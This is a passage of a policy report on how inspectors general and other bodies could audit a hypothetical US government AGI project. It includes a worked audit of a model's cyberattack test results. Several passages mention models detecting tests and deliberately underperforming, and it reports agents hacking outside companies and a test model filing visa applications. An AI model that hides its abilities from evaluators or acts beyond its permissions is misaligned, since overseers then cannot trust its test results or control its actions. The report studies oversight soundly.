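A president can also leave the post empty. The defense inspector general's office had no confirmed head for almost seven years, under three presidents, from early 2016 until Storch arrived. In the 2022 defense bill, Congress required the President to explain why if he has not nominated anyone within 210 days of a vacancy. The rule does not force him to nominate anyone, and it does not press the Senate to vote.

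An acting inspector general can do good work, as Fine and Stebbins did. But one who wants the permanent job needs the President's nomination, and may be reluctant to publish a report that would annoy him.

### Who checks the inspectors general

An inspector general can also abuse the post, and officials who complain about one are not always trying to escape scrutiny. CIGIE's Integrity Committee, made up mainly of inspectors general, reviews allegations against inspectors general and their senior staff. GAO criticized the committee's work in a June 2026 review.

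*Who's Watching the Watchdogs?* (Lucas, 2026) summarizes the findings for the Daily Signal, a conservative news outlet. The law sets a 150-day deadline for completing an investigation, but the shortest took 427 days and the longest took three years. Only 24% of the committee's cases met all of its time limits, and most of those must have been complaints it closed without a full investigation.

GAO found problems with fairness as well as speed. The committee used an improper second round of review, which could discard complaints that deserved investigation. Its final reports sometimes departed from the conclusions of the office that investigated. It also did not always record when members stepped aside because of a conflict of interest. GAO made eight recommendations, and Mason, as CIGIE's chair, agreed with all of them in principle.

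Because of these failures, an employee with a valid complaint against an inspector general may work under that person for years. An innocent inspector general spends those years under suspicion, and an agency head can use the open case as a reason to ignore the office's reports.

In 2024 the Daily Signal reported allegations that the committee was selectively pursuing Joseph Cuffari, the Trump-appointed inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, after he criticized the Biden administration's border policies. House Republicans then asked GAO to review the committee. Most of the committee's cases ran late, so the missed deadlines do not show that it singled Cuffari out. However, its weak records of recusals make it hard for the committee to prove that it treated him fairly.

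The House Oversight Committee has since warned that it might stop CIGIE from investigating inspectors general. Newhouse (2026), in *Who watches the watchdogs?*, discussed GAO's findings alongside the administration's removal of nearly 20 inspectors general and its hold on the council's money. If Congress gave the job to agency heads or the White House, it would repeat the problem of Hayden's inquiry by letting officials investigate the inspectors general who scrutinize them.

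Newhouse (2026), in *Inspectors general are facing an identity crisis*, reported in September that a panel of former inspectors general who had led the council had recommended several reforms to preserve the offices' independence. Lerner (2026), in *The identity crisis threatening federal watchdogs*, sees inspectors general as caught between the executive branch's priorities and the independence their statutes provide for.

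Mason's reply to GAO suggests a more modest reform. The Integrity Committee has no investigators of its own, so it borrows them from inspector general offices that have their own cases to finish. A small permanent staff with its own budget would remove the main excuse for delay, and one inspector general's employees would no longer have to investigate another inspector general. But if the money came through CIGIE, the White House budget office could withhold it again.

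## What auditing a government AGI project would require

An inspector general could check fairly easily whether a government AGI project had followed its own safety rules, but it would be much harder to check whether the project's safety claims were true. The office would need staff who can test advanced AI models and permission to run the project's models, and it would have to finish before managers act on the results.

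The US government has not announced an AGI project of its own. If it started one, the choice of agency would largely determine which inspector general had jurisdiction. A project run entirely inside the White House would have no inspector general.

### What internal audit is

The Institute of Internal Auditors, which sets the profession's main standards, defines internal auditing as an "independent, objective assurance and advisory service". Internal auditors evaluate how well an organization governs itself, manages its risks and controls its work. "Assurance" means examining the evidence for a claim and telling someone in authority how far to trust it. In a company, auditors normally give this assurance to the board, because it oversees the managers whose work they check.

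GAO's Yellow Book requires the head of an internal audit office to sit outside the unit under audit, answer to the top of the agency or its governing body, and be far enough from political pressure to report without fear of reprisal. Its standards are stricter for auditors who report to outsiders. For example, if the executive appoints the chief auditor, the legislature should confirm the appointment and have some oversight of any removal.

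Three other kinds of work are easy to confuse with internal audit.

| Work | Central question | Example in an AGI project |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | What could go wrong, and what should managers do about it? | Managers delay a training run until security improves |
| Safety testing | What can this model do? | Engineers measure whether it can carry out a cyberattack |
| Internal audit | Do the controls work, and can leaders trust the test results? | Auditors check how the engineers ran the test and what they left out |
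| Outside regulation | May the project go ahead? | A licensing body refuses permission |

Auditors have to stay out of the other three jobs. If they helped choose a danger threshold or run a safety test, they would later be judging their own work.

An inspector general fits most of the definition of an internal auditor, because the office runs no programs and reports above the managers it examines. The office also investigates crimes and reports to Congress, which go beyond an ordinary internal auditor's job. The definition fits worst when the agency head personally runs a project, because he then receives the audit of his own work. A President might well put a cabinet secretary directly in charge of a project as important as AGI, and Congress would then be the only recipient of the findings not involved in running it.

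### From the 2024 proposal to the present

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. MeriTalk reported that this was its top recommendation. The Commission wanted the government to offer long-term contracts to leading AI and data-center companies, and Snider (2024), in *The New Cold War*, described the plan as a public-private partnership. Much of the work would therefore have taken place inside companies.

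Two years later the government has several large AI efforts, but none of the publicly known ones is a project to build AGI. In September 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence", so an office with that phrase in its title may do ordinary work.

The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced in October, coordinates federal policy. Jay Clayton, who became Director of National Intelligence in August, leads the force, which reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). According to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, it will not operate as a research laboratory. The force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day deadline for its report to Trump, according to Gold's *White House's AI task force gets to work* (2026). The report is therefore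 due around 12 February 2027.

The Super Intelligence Force has asked the President's science advisers to study AI risks, including "model control and accountability". One of its vice chairs, the defense under secretary Emil Michael, will build a system for AI companies to warn the government of breaches and similar incidents. The force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, criticized the initiative as lacking a durable strategy backed by Congress, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

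The Pentagon's Super Intelligence Office is the renamed Chief Digital and AI Office. It deploys AI tools across the military, including the Maven Smart System, which helps commanders follow a battlefield and direct forces. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* says the office's existing programs will continue unchanged. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that after the change, the office's website named only two of its officials, and spokespeople would not confirm who runs Maven. An inspector general could demand the name, but a whistleblower or a legislator without access to the office would find it harder to work out who is responsible for a failure.

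The Energy Department's Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025, uses AI to speed up scientific research. Developers have committed $2.4 billion in computing power to it, according to Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026), an opinion article in favor of focusing the mission on curing cancer.

For now, the administration mostly relies on companies to check themselves, including through auditors who would work for the companies that hire them. On 3 December 2026, its task force met six companies that had signed a voluntary AI accord in September. They agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year to monitor model safety, and to aim for a board committee to review their compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

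Some people want the government to nationalize AI companies. Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) argued in October that the technology is too dangerous to leave to wealthy owners. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) answered earlier calls of this kind by pointing out that people have demanded political control of every major new technology. A serious accident could quickly change the debate, and an audit office would be easier to design before a project exists than after its managers are established.

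### Which inspector general would have jurisdiction

| Where the project sits | Inspector general | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Department | Defense, and also the NSA's if that agency takes part | The Secretary may stop an audit on national-security grounds |
| Energy Department | Energy | Managers still control who gets access |
| The DNI's office | Intelligence community (IC IG) | The DNI may stop an audit, and the office cannot compel testimony from outsiders |
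| White House | None | No inspector general could open an audit |
| Private contractor | That of the agency paying for the work | Jurisdiction depends on what the agency pays for |

The Department of Energy could plausibly host the project because its national laboratories already run huge supercomputers for secret nuclear weapons work. The 1978 Act gives the Energy Secretary no power to stop an audit on national-security grounds. Legally, that would make Energy's inspector general harder to block than the defense inspector general or the IC IG. Energy's auditors would still need someone to grant them access to the classified project, and another agency that supplied secret data might refuse to share it with them.

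The project would be hardest to audit if the White House ran it. Section 415 of title 5, which extends inspectors general to smaller federal bodies, excludes the Executive Office of the President. GAO could try to audit the project instead, but it has had trouble getting White House records before. In 2002, a federal judge dismissed its lawsuit for records of an energy task force led by Vice President Dick Cheney, ruling that the head of GAO had no standing to sue.

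The White House could direct an AGI project while an agency did all the engineering, just as it directed the warrantless surveillance that the NSA carried out. The agency's inspector general could then examine the engineering but not the White House decisions behind it.

An inspector general's access to a contractor depends on the contractor's agreement with the government. If the Defense Department paid a company to train a model, the defense inspector general could trace the spending and subpoena the company's documents and former staff. If the company instead trained the same model with its own money and sold the department access to it, the inspector general would have a weaker claim to the training records. An agency could avoid a dispute over those records by writing audit rights into the contract before work begins.

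The Super Intelligence Force is an example of a joint project that could escape a full audit. Its four leaders come from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the Defense Department, the Federal Trade Commission and the Office of Personnel Management. Each agency's inspector general can examine that agency's part of the work, but the force reports to the White House, which has no inspector general.

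### A design with three separate bodies

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) assumes that the government has brought AGI development into a single project under its direct control. She takes no position on whether it should. She interviewed experts in AI safety and governance, and proposes seven safety features. She would divide oversight among three bodies.

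- **An internal audit team** would check that staff follow the safety rules and look for gaps in the way the project manages risk. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that a special inspector general could provide it.
- **A risk-monitoring team** would estimate the chance of a catastrophe at each major stage, and forecast the risk several stages ahead. It would not decide what to do about that risk.
- **A civilian board** of technical experts would decide whether the project could train a larger model or put a new one to use. Congress would make its decisions binding.

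For each model, the engineers would have to present a safety case to the board before the main training run, after it, before staff used the model internally, and whenever they wanted to give it more access to computers or data. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the next step is safe. A supermajority of the board would have to agree. The burden of proof would therefore be on the engineers, as it is on the designers of a nuclear reactor.

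Hastings-Woodhouse would separate the people who estimate risk from those who manage it, because managers under pressure to beat a rival country may persuade themselves that a risk is small. She acknowledges that a 1983 National Research Council report on risk assessment declined to recommend separate staff because the two groups might stop talking to each other. She thinks the stakes justify separation here, and proposes weekly meetings so the groups keep sharing information.

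She admits that the plan is also weak because nobody has a reliable method for estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe, and experts disagree enormously. A figure such as "2%" from the risk-monitoring team could look more scientific than it was. Auditors could still check whether the team had explained its assumptions, recorded disagreements and updated its estimates when earlier forecasts failed.

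The audit team that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes has too many jobs. She suggests that its members could also sit on panels that settle technical disagreements, and she models the team on a group at the AI company Anthropic that tries to make the company's safety techniques fail. Both jobs are valuable. But an auditor who had helped settle a dispute about a test could not later give an independent opinion on it, and trying to break a safety technique is closer to testing than to auditing. It would be better to give the panels to other experts and let the auditors repeat tests only to check a claim.

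#### Why she wants specialists

Hastings-Woodhouse thinks the defense inspector general and GAO could provide a useful foundation. The defense inspector general might cover a project set up as a defense contract, and GAO has examined comparable partnerships, such as the government's effort to develop Covid-19 vaccines. But she thinks neither is likely to have the "deep technical expertise" needed to test how an AGI project manages its risks. A safety measure can appear to work even when it has failed. For example, a model might behave well in a test because it detects that it is being tested.

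She also notes that few people have experience in both AI and auditing, because assessing the risks of AI is such a new job. She names risk managers from other dangerous industries and staff from independent research groups such as METR as possible recruits. METR has evaluated models for OpenAI and Anthropic, so its researchers have relevant experience. An inspector general would have to keep them from auditing work they had previously done for a company in the project.

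Her judgment of GAO is a little harsh. GAO has had a science and technology team since 2019, and in 2021 it published a framework for auditing AI systems that covers governance, data, performance and monitoring. Auditors can use the framework to decide what to ask, but they need specialists to recognize when an engineer's answer is wrong.

### The special inspectors general of 2008

Congress created two special inspectors general in 2008. SIGAR tracked US spending on rebuilding Afghanistan, and SIGTARP covered the Troubled Asset Relief Program, the bank rescue that followed that year's financial crisis.

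Several features of SIGAR's statute would suit an AGI project. The office covered several departments and reported to Congress every quarter, twice as often as an ordinary inspector general. Congress barred officials at the Defense and State Departments and the foreign aid agency from stopping SIGAR's audits. It also let SIGAR hire staff outside some of the usual civil-service rules, which would help an office recruit AI researchers quickly.

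SIGAR closed on 31 January 2026, after Congress set an end date. Its last major report found that waste, fraud and abuse had cost at least $26 billion of the roughly $148 billion that Congress had provided. Much of the money was gone before the office existed, because reconstruction began in 2002, six years before Congress created it. An AGI project might train and deploy several generations of models in six years.

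SIGTARP started within months of the program it oversaw. It operated largely as a law-enforcement agency, and its investigations recovered more than $11 billion before it closed in March 2024. It had to defend its independence early on, when the Treasury Department asked the Justice Department during a 2009 dispute over documents whether the Treasury Secretary had authority over SIGTARP. Treasury later withdrew the question.

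Both offices mainly tracked spending, and Congress planned from the start for them to close as their programs wound down. Neither feature suits an AGI project, which could spend every dollar properly and still build something dangerous, and whose models could remain in use for years after the last construction payment. Congress could keep the office open as long as the government runs or stores the project's models. It would also need to explicitly authorize the office to examine safety and security as well as spending.

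### Auditing a claim that a model is below a danger threshold

Suppose the Defense Department runs the project. Its rules bar staff from connecting a model to outside networks if the model succeeds in more than 20% of simulated cyberattacks. Engineers report that a new model succeeded in six of 50 attempts, or 12%, and ask permission to connect it. The defense inspector general opens an audit.

Under the Yellow Book, auditors develop a finding by identifying the rule that applied, what happened, why the two differed, and what harm could follow. To audit a government AGI project this way, they would have to answer five questions.

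| Question | Records | People to interview | Test access | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did managers set the 20% limit before seeing results? | Every version of the rule, with approvals and emails | Those who wrote and approved it | None | Auditing |
| Did engineers test the right model? | Training logs and digital fingerprints of the model files | Training engineers | Permission to fingerprint the stored model | Software engineering |
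| Did the test show the model's full ability? | Instructions, tools and time limits for each attempt | Test designers and staff who objected | Freedom to rerun the test with better tools | AI engineering and cybersecurity |
| Did the report count every result? | Complete logs, including failed and discarded attempts | Staff who ran and scored the test | Permission to rescore attempts | Statistics |
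| Could the model have hidden its ability? | Its written reasoning and results from related tests | Safety researchers | Permission to retrain a copy and look inside it | AI safety research |

A statistician would quickly see that 50 attempts are too few to establish whether the model stays within the limit. If it succeeded six times in 50, its true success rate could plausibly be from about 5% to 24% (a 95% confidence interval), so the engineers' result is consistent with a model that exceeds the limit.

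The auditors might find a second problem in the logs. Say the engineers actually ran 58 attempts and threw out eight because of computer faults, but in five of those eight the model had already broken into its target before the fault occurred. Counting all 58, it succeeded 11 times, or 19%. This wouldn't necessarily mean anyone was dishonest, because a tired engineer could easily have discarded every faulty run without checking how far the model had got.

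The rule itself may also be poor, because it counts single attempts and an attacker could try ten times. If each attempt had a separate 12% chance of success, the chance that at least one of the ten would succeed is about 72%. Real attempts on the same target are rarely independent, since a model may solve some targets every time and others never. The auditors would have to run repeated attempts on each target to measure the actual chance.

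Auditors would find it hardest to determine whether the model had concealed its ability. Hastings-Woodhouse describes evidence that models can sometimes tell a test from real use and might deliberately underperform. Auditors could retrain a copy on similar tasks and see whether its score jumped, or look for signs in the model's reasoning that it had detected the test. A jump in the score would be a strong warning, but the lack of one would be weak evidence that nothing was wrong.

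#### Running the model

An inspector general's legal right to an agency's records and "other materials" might cover the model's files, but it does not clearly include a right to run the model. To run it, auditors would also need the project's computers and an engineer's help. Congress could remove the doubt by giving the inspector general an explicit right to test the model and a set share of computing time.

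The auditors should work on the project's own secure machines, because each extra copy of the model gives spies another chance to steal it. They would also have to contain the model while testing it. Townhall describes how more than a thousand OpenAI agents hacked outside companies in July 2026. Stan reported that the Super Intelligence Force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. An audit that removed a model's safeguards to measure its full ability could cause a similar accident.

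Audits may also be too slow. The defense inspector general's staff took more than six months to review one Signal chat, while the project might want to connect its model within days. To keep up, auditors could attend important tests as observers, receive the logs as project staff produced them, and send the board a short note before it voted. They would need to avoid giving or withholding approval, because either would make them part of the decision.

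In the example, the auditors could report that the evidence did not show the model was below the 20% limit and that staff had discarded successful attacks without proper review, but they couldn't conclude that the model was dangerous. They could recommend that managers repeat the test with several hundred attempts. In the meantime, the inspector general could not stop anyone from connecting the model, a power the board has in Hastings-Woodhouse's design.

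### Who could do the work

Published audits of military AI have mostly covered management and ordinary computer security. In 2020 the Defense Department's inspector general found that military organizations and contractors had not consistently used basic safeguards, such as strong passwords and network monitoring, to protect the data and technology in the department's AI projects. In 2022 the same office evaluated how the department managed contracts for Project Maven, which uses AI to analyze images and other data. GAO reported in December 2023 that the department had not defined its AI workforce and so could not identify who belonged to it.

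This work would be useful in an AGI project. A thief could steal a model through a weak password, and managers who don't know which of their staff work on AI can't easily check those employees' qualifications. An existing inspector general's office could answer the first question in the audit above, and probably the second with some help. None of the three reviews required auditors to test whether a model could do something dangerous, so they provide no evidence that the offices could answer the third or fifth.

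Some of these skills may exist in classified work, or among staff who joined more recently. The Yellow Book also lets auditors bring in outside specialists if they check the specialists' competence and independence. Finding enough specialists will be difficult. Six companies have promised to hire external auditors by the end of 2026, and they will probably compete for the same small group of people, at salaries an inspector general can't match.

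In August 2026, OpenAI's *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* announced that the company would give government oversight bodies in democracies $5 million in training, technical support and credits for its own products. The company also plans to test tools that help reviewers reconstruct how AI contributed to a government decision. It says that the institutions will keep control of their evidence and findings, and that the tools will work with other companies' models where feasible.

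OpenAI's offer addresses a real need, since a small office can't read millions of log entries by hand. But the entire offer is less than 1% of what the Pentagon committed to one data platform in a single order in July, which ExecutiveGov put at $821 million. OpenAI designed the program to help oversight bodies examine how governments use AI, not to check how a laboratory builds it.

OpenAI has a clear interest in the outcome because it sells AI to governments and would be an obvious contractor for a national AGI project. Free credits could make an inspector general's staff dependent on its products, and auditors trained by OpenAI might learn to look for the failures it already knows about. An office could reasonably use the company's tools to sort records from another agency's purchasing program, but it should not rely on them to decide whether an OpenAI model had passed a safety test. Congress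 could avoid the conflict by paying for the training and tools itself, and $5 million would add very little to the budget of such a large project.

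## Whether an inspector general would last as auditor of an AGI project

An inspector general could probably keep auditing a government AGI project as long as the President and the agency head tolerated it. The office would be much less likely to survive a serious dispute with them. Even without a dispute, its findings could arrive after the project's managers had moved on to a more capable model.

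Relying on an inspector general as the project's lasting auditor requires six premises:

1. The office has jurisdiction over the whole project and staff skilled enough to judge it.
2. Its auditors can see what matters.
3. Nobody can stop them without Congress finding out.
4. Their findings reach someone who is able and willing to act.
5. The office survives a conflict with the President.
6. It works fast enough for its findings to be useful.

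If each of the six premises independently had an 80% chance of holding, the chance that all six held would be about 26%. In practice they are linked, because a President could secure most of them or undermine several at once, depending on whether he or she wanted the audit to succeed.

### Jurisdiction and skill

An existing office could send cleared auditors on the project's first day, and Congress could give that office jurisdiction across agencies, as it did with the inspector general for Afghanistan reconstruction. Specialists in testing AI models are harder to hire than auditors, and an office can easily lose them. The Trump administration has restricted hiring and funding at inspector general offices, according to Executive Functions' *Inspectors General in Trump 2.0*.

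For now, AI models could do only part of the work of the specialists a small office can't hire. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff did not consider any of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models are better at coding and other work that a computer can check automatically, so they could help auditors search logs or rescore test attempts. People would still have to decide which tests to run. That is becoming more difficult because the model capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026).

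Congress could keep an inspector general in place as auditor of an AGI project by passing a clear statute and providing enough money, but it would have to keep funding the office for as long as the project lasted.

### Access to the project

METR's review of Anthropic offers some evidence that outsiders can examine an AI developer closely. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with access to data on training and computing power, results from unreleased models, and interviews with staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times.

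But Anthropic had invited METR. Managers who didn't want an audit could delay it, as happened when the NSA's inspector general had to wait ten months to see the warrantless surveillance program. Fox has asked Congress for explicit power to inspect all intelligence systems, without exceptions for "novel technologies". That power should remove any doubt about his right to examine an AI model, but an unwilling official could still delay giving him a login.

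A better remedy would be for Congress to forbid the project to spend money until the inspector general certified that managers had read in his staff and connected them to the test logs. Any delay in giving the auditors access would then hold up the managers' own work.

Hastings-Woodhouse would also require engineers to report to the audit team at regular intervals, whenever the effective computing power behind a model grew by a set amount, and whenever a model showed an ability on a list of dangerous ones. Auditors could then learn of a new ability without knowing to ask about it. Someone could still hide a result, so she also proposes a channel for staff who disagree with their managers, with a representative to speak for them and keep them anonymous.

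### Stopping an audit quietly

An agency head has to explain a formal prohibition to Congress, but not a delay. An inspector general can also decide not to start an audit, and the rules on prohibitions don't cover that choice.

Platte Moring, the defense inspector general, froze a proposal from his staff to evaluate how the military chose targets in its strikes on boats suspected of smuggling cocaine. Executive Functions, citing the *New York Times*, reports that he wanted to consult the department's leaders first and worried that the review "could become highly political". His later report on the war with Iran showed that he is not simply a loyalist, but the public learned of the frozen proposal from a newspaper.

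METR's arrangement with Anthropic suggests a partial remedy. Anthropic could redact nonpublic information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. But METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss.

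Congress could require the inspector general of an AGI project to publish a similar list every quarter. It would cover each audit that someone had prohibited, delayed or shelved, with the secret details in a classified annex. Readers would still have to trust the auditor about evidence they couldn't see. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, called Anthropic's redactions irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress. A public list would make it harder to stop an audit secretly, but it would not restart an audit that had been stopped.

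### Whether findings change conduct

An inspector general changes an agency's conduct mostly through publicity, pressure from Congress and referrals to law enforcement, according to *Executive Privilege and Inspectors General* (*Texas Law Review*). The main study of how well this works in national security is law professor Shirin Sinnar's *Protecting Rights from Within* (2013).

#### Five investigations after 9/11

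Sinnar compared five inspector general reviews at the Justice, Homeland Security and Defense departments and the CIA. They covered:

- the detention of hundreds of Muslim immigrants after the attacks of 11 September 2001
- the FBI's use of national security letters, which demand phone, email and other records
- the CIA's interrogation of terrorism suspects
- the transfer of a Canadian citizen, Maher Arar, to Syria
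- the military's monitoring of domestic protests

Sinnar assessed whether the reviews made secret practices public, identified violations and other wrongful conduct, helped victims, held officials responsible, and changed rules to prevent further abuse. She did not expect one office to achieve all five goals, but she argued that anyone who wants inspectors general to make up for weak courts should test them on all five.

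The Justice Department inspector general's review of the FBI's "exigent letters" had the clearest effect. The FBI had used these letters to obtain phone records on hundreds of occasions, falsely telling phone companies that it had already requested grand jury subpoenas and claiming emergencies that often did not exist. Nobody outside the FBI knew enough to sue. Staff sharply reduced their use of the letters once they knew the inspector general was investigating, and the FBI banned them after he exposed the practice in 2007. However, the FBI then claimed a new legal basis for requesting the same kind of records. The inspector general asked Congress to control the use of this legal basis, but Congress had not acted by the time *Inspectors General and National Security Oversight* (Sinnar 2012) was written.

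The other reviews had similar limits. Several revealed important facts and led agencies to end particular abuses or improve their procedures, and some lower-level employees faced consequences. But they rarely led to remedies for victims, consequences for senior officials or new limits on what an agency could choose to do. Sinnar's five cases can't show how often inspectors general typically succeed, but they include some of the office's strongest work, so ordinary reviews probably have at least the same limits.

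#### The CIA's record

*One Lantern in the Darkest Night* (Check and Radsan, 2010) is less favorable about the CIA's inspector general. It compares major investigations before and after Congress gave the office a statutory basis and finds "mixed" results.

The office did well with isolated problems. After it criticized officers' conduct in Guatemala, the CIA dismissed several of them. It had much less effect on large institutional failures, such as the CIA's failure to catch Aldrich Ames, an officer who sold secrets to the Soviet Union. Its report on the CIA's performance before 9/11 took nearly three years to come out, and pressure from the CIA director caused almost a year of that delay. The inspector general also omitted recommendations on discipline, although Congress had asked who should be held accountable.

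Check and Radsan also thought reporters had found the biggest stories before the inspector general's office did. That judgment is too harsh in the case of the interrogation program, because John Helgerson's office opened its wider review in January 2003, almost three years before the *Washington Post* revealed the CIA's secret prisons. Check and Radsan acknowledged that they had fewer than ten public cases and could not count the violations the office had deterred.

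#### What this implies for an AGI project

Both studies suggest that an inspector general could persuade managers to keep better test logs or to review failed attempts before discarding them. Persuading the government to delay its most important technology project would be much harder.

Sinnar notes that the people harmed by national-security abuses often belonged to unpopular groups, which gave politicians little reason to act. A dangerous AI model could harm politicians' own voters, so politicians might have more reason to support an AGI project's inspector general. But the project's benefits might seem immediate and its danger uncertain, and legislators who had promised to beat a rival country might not want to hear that the project should slow down.

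Support from both parties would matter a great deal. Executive Functions suggests that the Signal inquiry survived partly because the Senate Armed Services Committee's leaders had jointly requested it. War on the Rocks' *An Attack on Inspector General Signals Something Much Bigger* describes the office as serving both Congress and the White House. Such an office needs at least one of them to want the answer. Congress could require a committee to hold a hearing within two weeks of a serious finding, but it can't make the members do anything afterward.

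### A conflict with the President

The President can dismiss the inspector general, so the best hope is that the office would keep working under someone else. The 2022 limits on acting inspectors general offer some support for that hope. When President Trump passed over an office's usual deputy, he appears to have chosen an eligible official and written to Congress each time, according to Executive Functions. In those letters, however, he denied that Congress could limit his power to remove any officer.

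The limits stop applying once the Senate confirms a successor. When Executive Functions reviewed the offices, the Senate had confirmed eight of Trump's nominees, most of whom had ties to his administration. One of the eight, T. March Bell at Health and Human Services, described his role as investigating "to support the initiatives of President Trump".

Such ties don't always make an inspector general timid. Anthony D'Esposito, a former Republican congressman who became the Labor Department's inspector general, investigated allegations of travel fraud and improper grants against Trump's Labor Secretary. Her chief of staff and deputy chief of staff resigned. Joseph Cuffari, the inspector general at Homeland Security, investigated Secretary Kristi Noem's $220 million advertising campaign.

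But these inquiries threatened cabinet secretaries, whom a President can replace. An AGI project could be the President's own priority, and an inspector general who questioned it would be challenging the person who can dismiss him. This premise is therefore weakest for a project the President favors, which is also where an independent audit would matter most.

### How much a model could improve during an audit

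According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), the length of task that AI models can reliably complete on their own has been doubling about every four months, whereas it previously doubled every seven. Length is measured by how long the task would take a person. The estimate depends on the method and the models included, and METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days.

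In one of Fox's cases, his staff waited 16 months for coordination with the FBI before they could interview a contractor. If the length of tasks a project's models could complete doubled every four months, it would double four times during that wait, for example from one hour to 16 hours. With METR's doubling time of 131 days, it would grow from one hour to about 13 hours.

| Wait or review | Length | Growth if task length doubles every 4 months | Growth if it doubles every 7 months |
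|---|---|---|---|
| METR's work at Anthropic | 78 days | 1.6 times | 1.3 times |
| Signal inquiry, from request to publication | 253 days | 4.2 times | 2.3 times |
| NSA inspector general's wait for access | 313 days | 5.9 times | 2.8 times |
| Fox's wait for the FBI | 16 months | 16 times | 4.9 times |

The last row exaggerates the likely delay, because it comes from a single misconduct case in which investigators needed the FBI. Auditors checking a safety test would normally have no reason to wait for criminal investigators. The NSA's delay is a better warning, because officials there were keeping an auditor out of a secret program.

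Task length is also an imperfect measure of what models can do at work. Naam calculated that models complete real tasks with 80% success only for tasks of up to about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Estimates based on benchmarks were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. He also found that task length at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than expected from the benchmark trend.

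Progress on real work was still fast. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that the company's agents completed on their own rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. A success rate can't be converted directly into task length, and neither measures danger. A model that becomes 16 times better at long coding tasks doesn't necessarily become 16 times more likely to cause a catastrophe.

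Some audit findings stay useful for years. If managers fail to protect their model files or routinely discard awkward results, the next model will have the same problem. Findings about what a particular model can do go out of date fastest. Auditors could report those in short notes before each decision and cover the project's controls in slower reviews.

Hastings-Woodhouse suggests an emergency channel for the most urgent news, modeled on CRITIC, a system the US government established in 1959. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time it took critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. A similar system could alert the auditors and the project's leaders at the same time. The auditors would still need time to work out what the alert meant. Even METR, with specialists and a cooperative company, needed 11 weeks to produce an estimate it considered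 very uncertain.

### Three other designs

Congress could give some of the work to a body that is harder to remove, more expert or better able to demand answers. At least one existing institution has each of these strengths, but none has all three.

#### The Government Accountability Office

GAO would help most in a conflict with the President, because the President can't dismiss its head, the Comptroller General, who serves one 15-year term. Congress can remove him by impeachment, or by a joint resolution for listed causes such as neglect of duty. GAO can start an audit itself or at a committee's request, and it can sue an agency that withholds records.

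GAO can't sue for records of activities that the President designates as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence, and he might designate much of a secret AGI project that way. GAO stopped auditing the CIA in 1962 because the agency would not give it enough access. In 2010 Congress told the DNI to write rules on GAO's access to intelligence agencies after consulting the Comptroller General, so the official in charge of those agencies had the final say on the terms.

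GAO has had more success elsewhere. By its own count, agencies carry out roughly three-quarters of its recommendations within four years. But Congress could not give GAO the power to stop a dangerous model, because the Supreme Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that Congress may not give executive power to an official it can remove. The Comptroller General can be removed by Congress but not by the President, so he has some protection from the President but could not give the project binding orders.

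#### The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board

Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988 to oversee safety at the sites where the Energy Department makes and maintains nuclear weapons. It has five seats for nuclear safety experts, who serve staggered five-year terms, and no more than three may belong to the same party. The board can subpoena witnesses and station inspectors at a site. It can't order the department to act, but the Energy Secretary must publicly accept or reject each recommendation. When the board finds an imminent or severe threat, it also sends its recommendation to the President.

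The department can publicly accept a recommendation and still act slowly. In 1994 the board urged it to stabilize plutonium and other dangerous materials left over when weapons production stopped. The department accepted but fell so far behind that the board issued another recommendation in 2000. In 2018 the department narrowed the board's access to information, and Congress responded the following year by strengthening the board's legal right to it.

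A board of technical experts would be better able to judge an AI safety test than most inspectors general, but it would also be easy to disable. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board normally needs three members for a quorum, so a President could weaken it by leaving seats empty. Its chairman, Sean Sullivan, privately proposed abolishing it in 2017.

*Institutionalizing Rights in the National Security Executive* (Sinnar 2015) describes how another expert body, a civil liberties board, overcame presidential neglect, helped by the controversy over Edward Snowden's surveillance leaks. In January 2025 President Trump removed three of the board's members, leaving it without a quorum.

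A board with binding authority, like the one Hastings-Woodhouse proposes, would fix the nuclear board's main weakness. But members who could block a training run would exercise executive power, and after *Trump v. Slaughter* a court would probably let the President dismiss them at will.

#### Australia's Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security

Australia has had an independent inspector-general for its intelligence agencies since 1987. The Prime Minister must consult the leader of the opposition before recommending someone for the post. The inspector-general serves for up to five years at a time, and the government can remove the officeholder only on limited grounds, such as misbehavior or incapacity.

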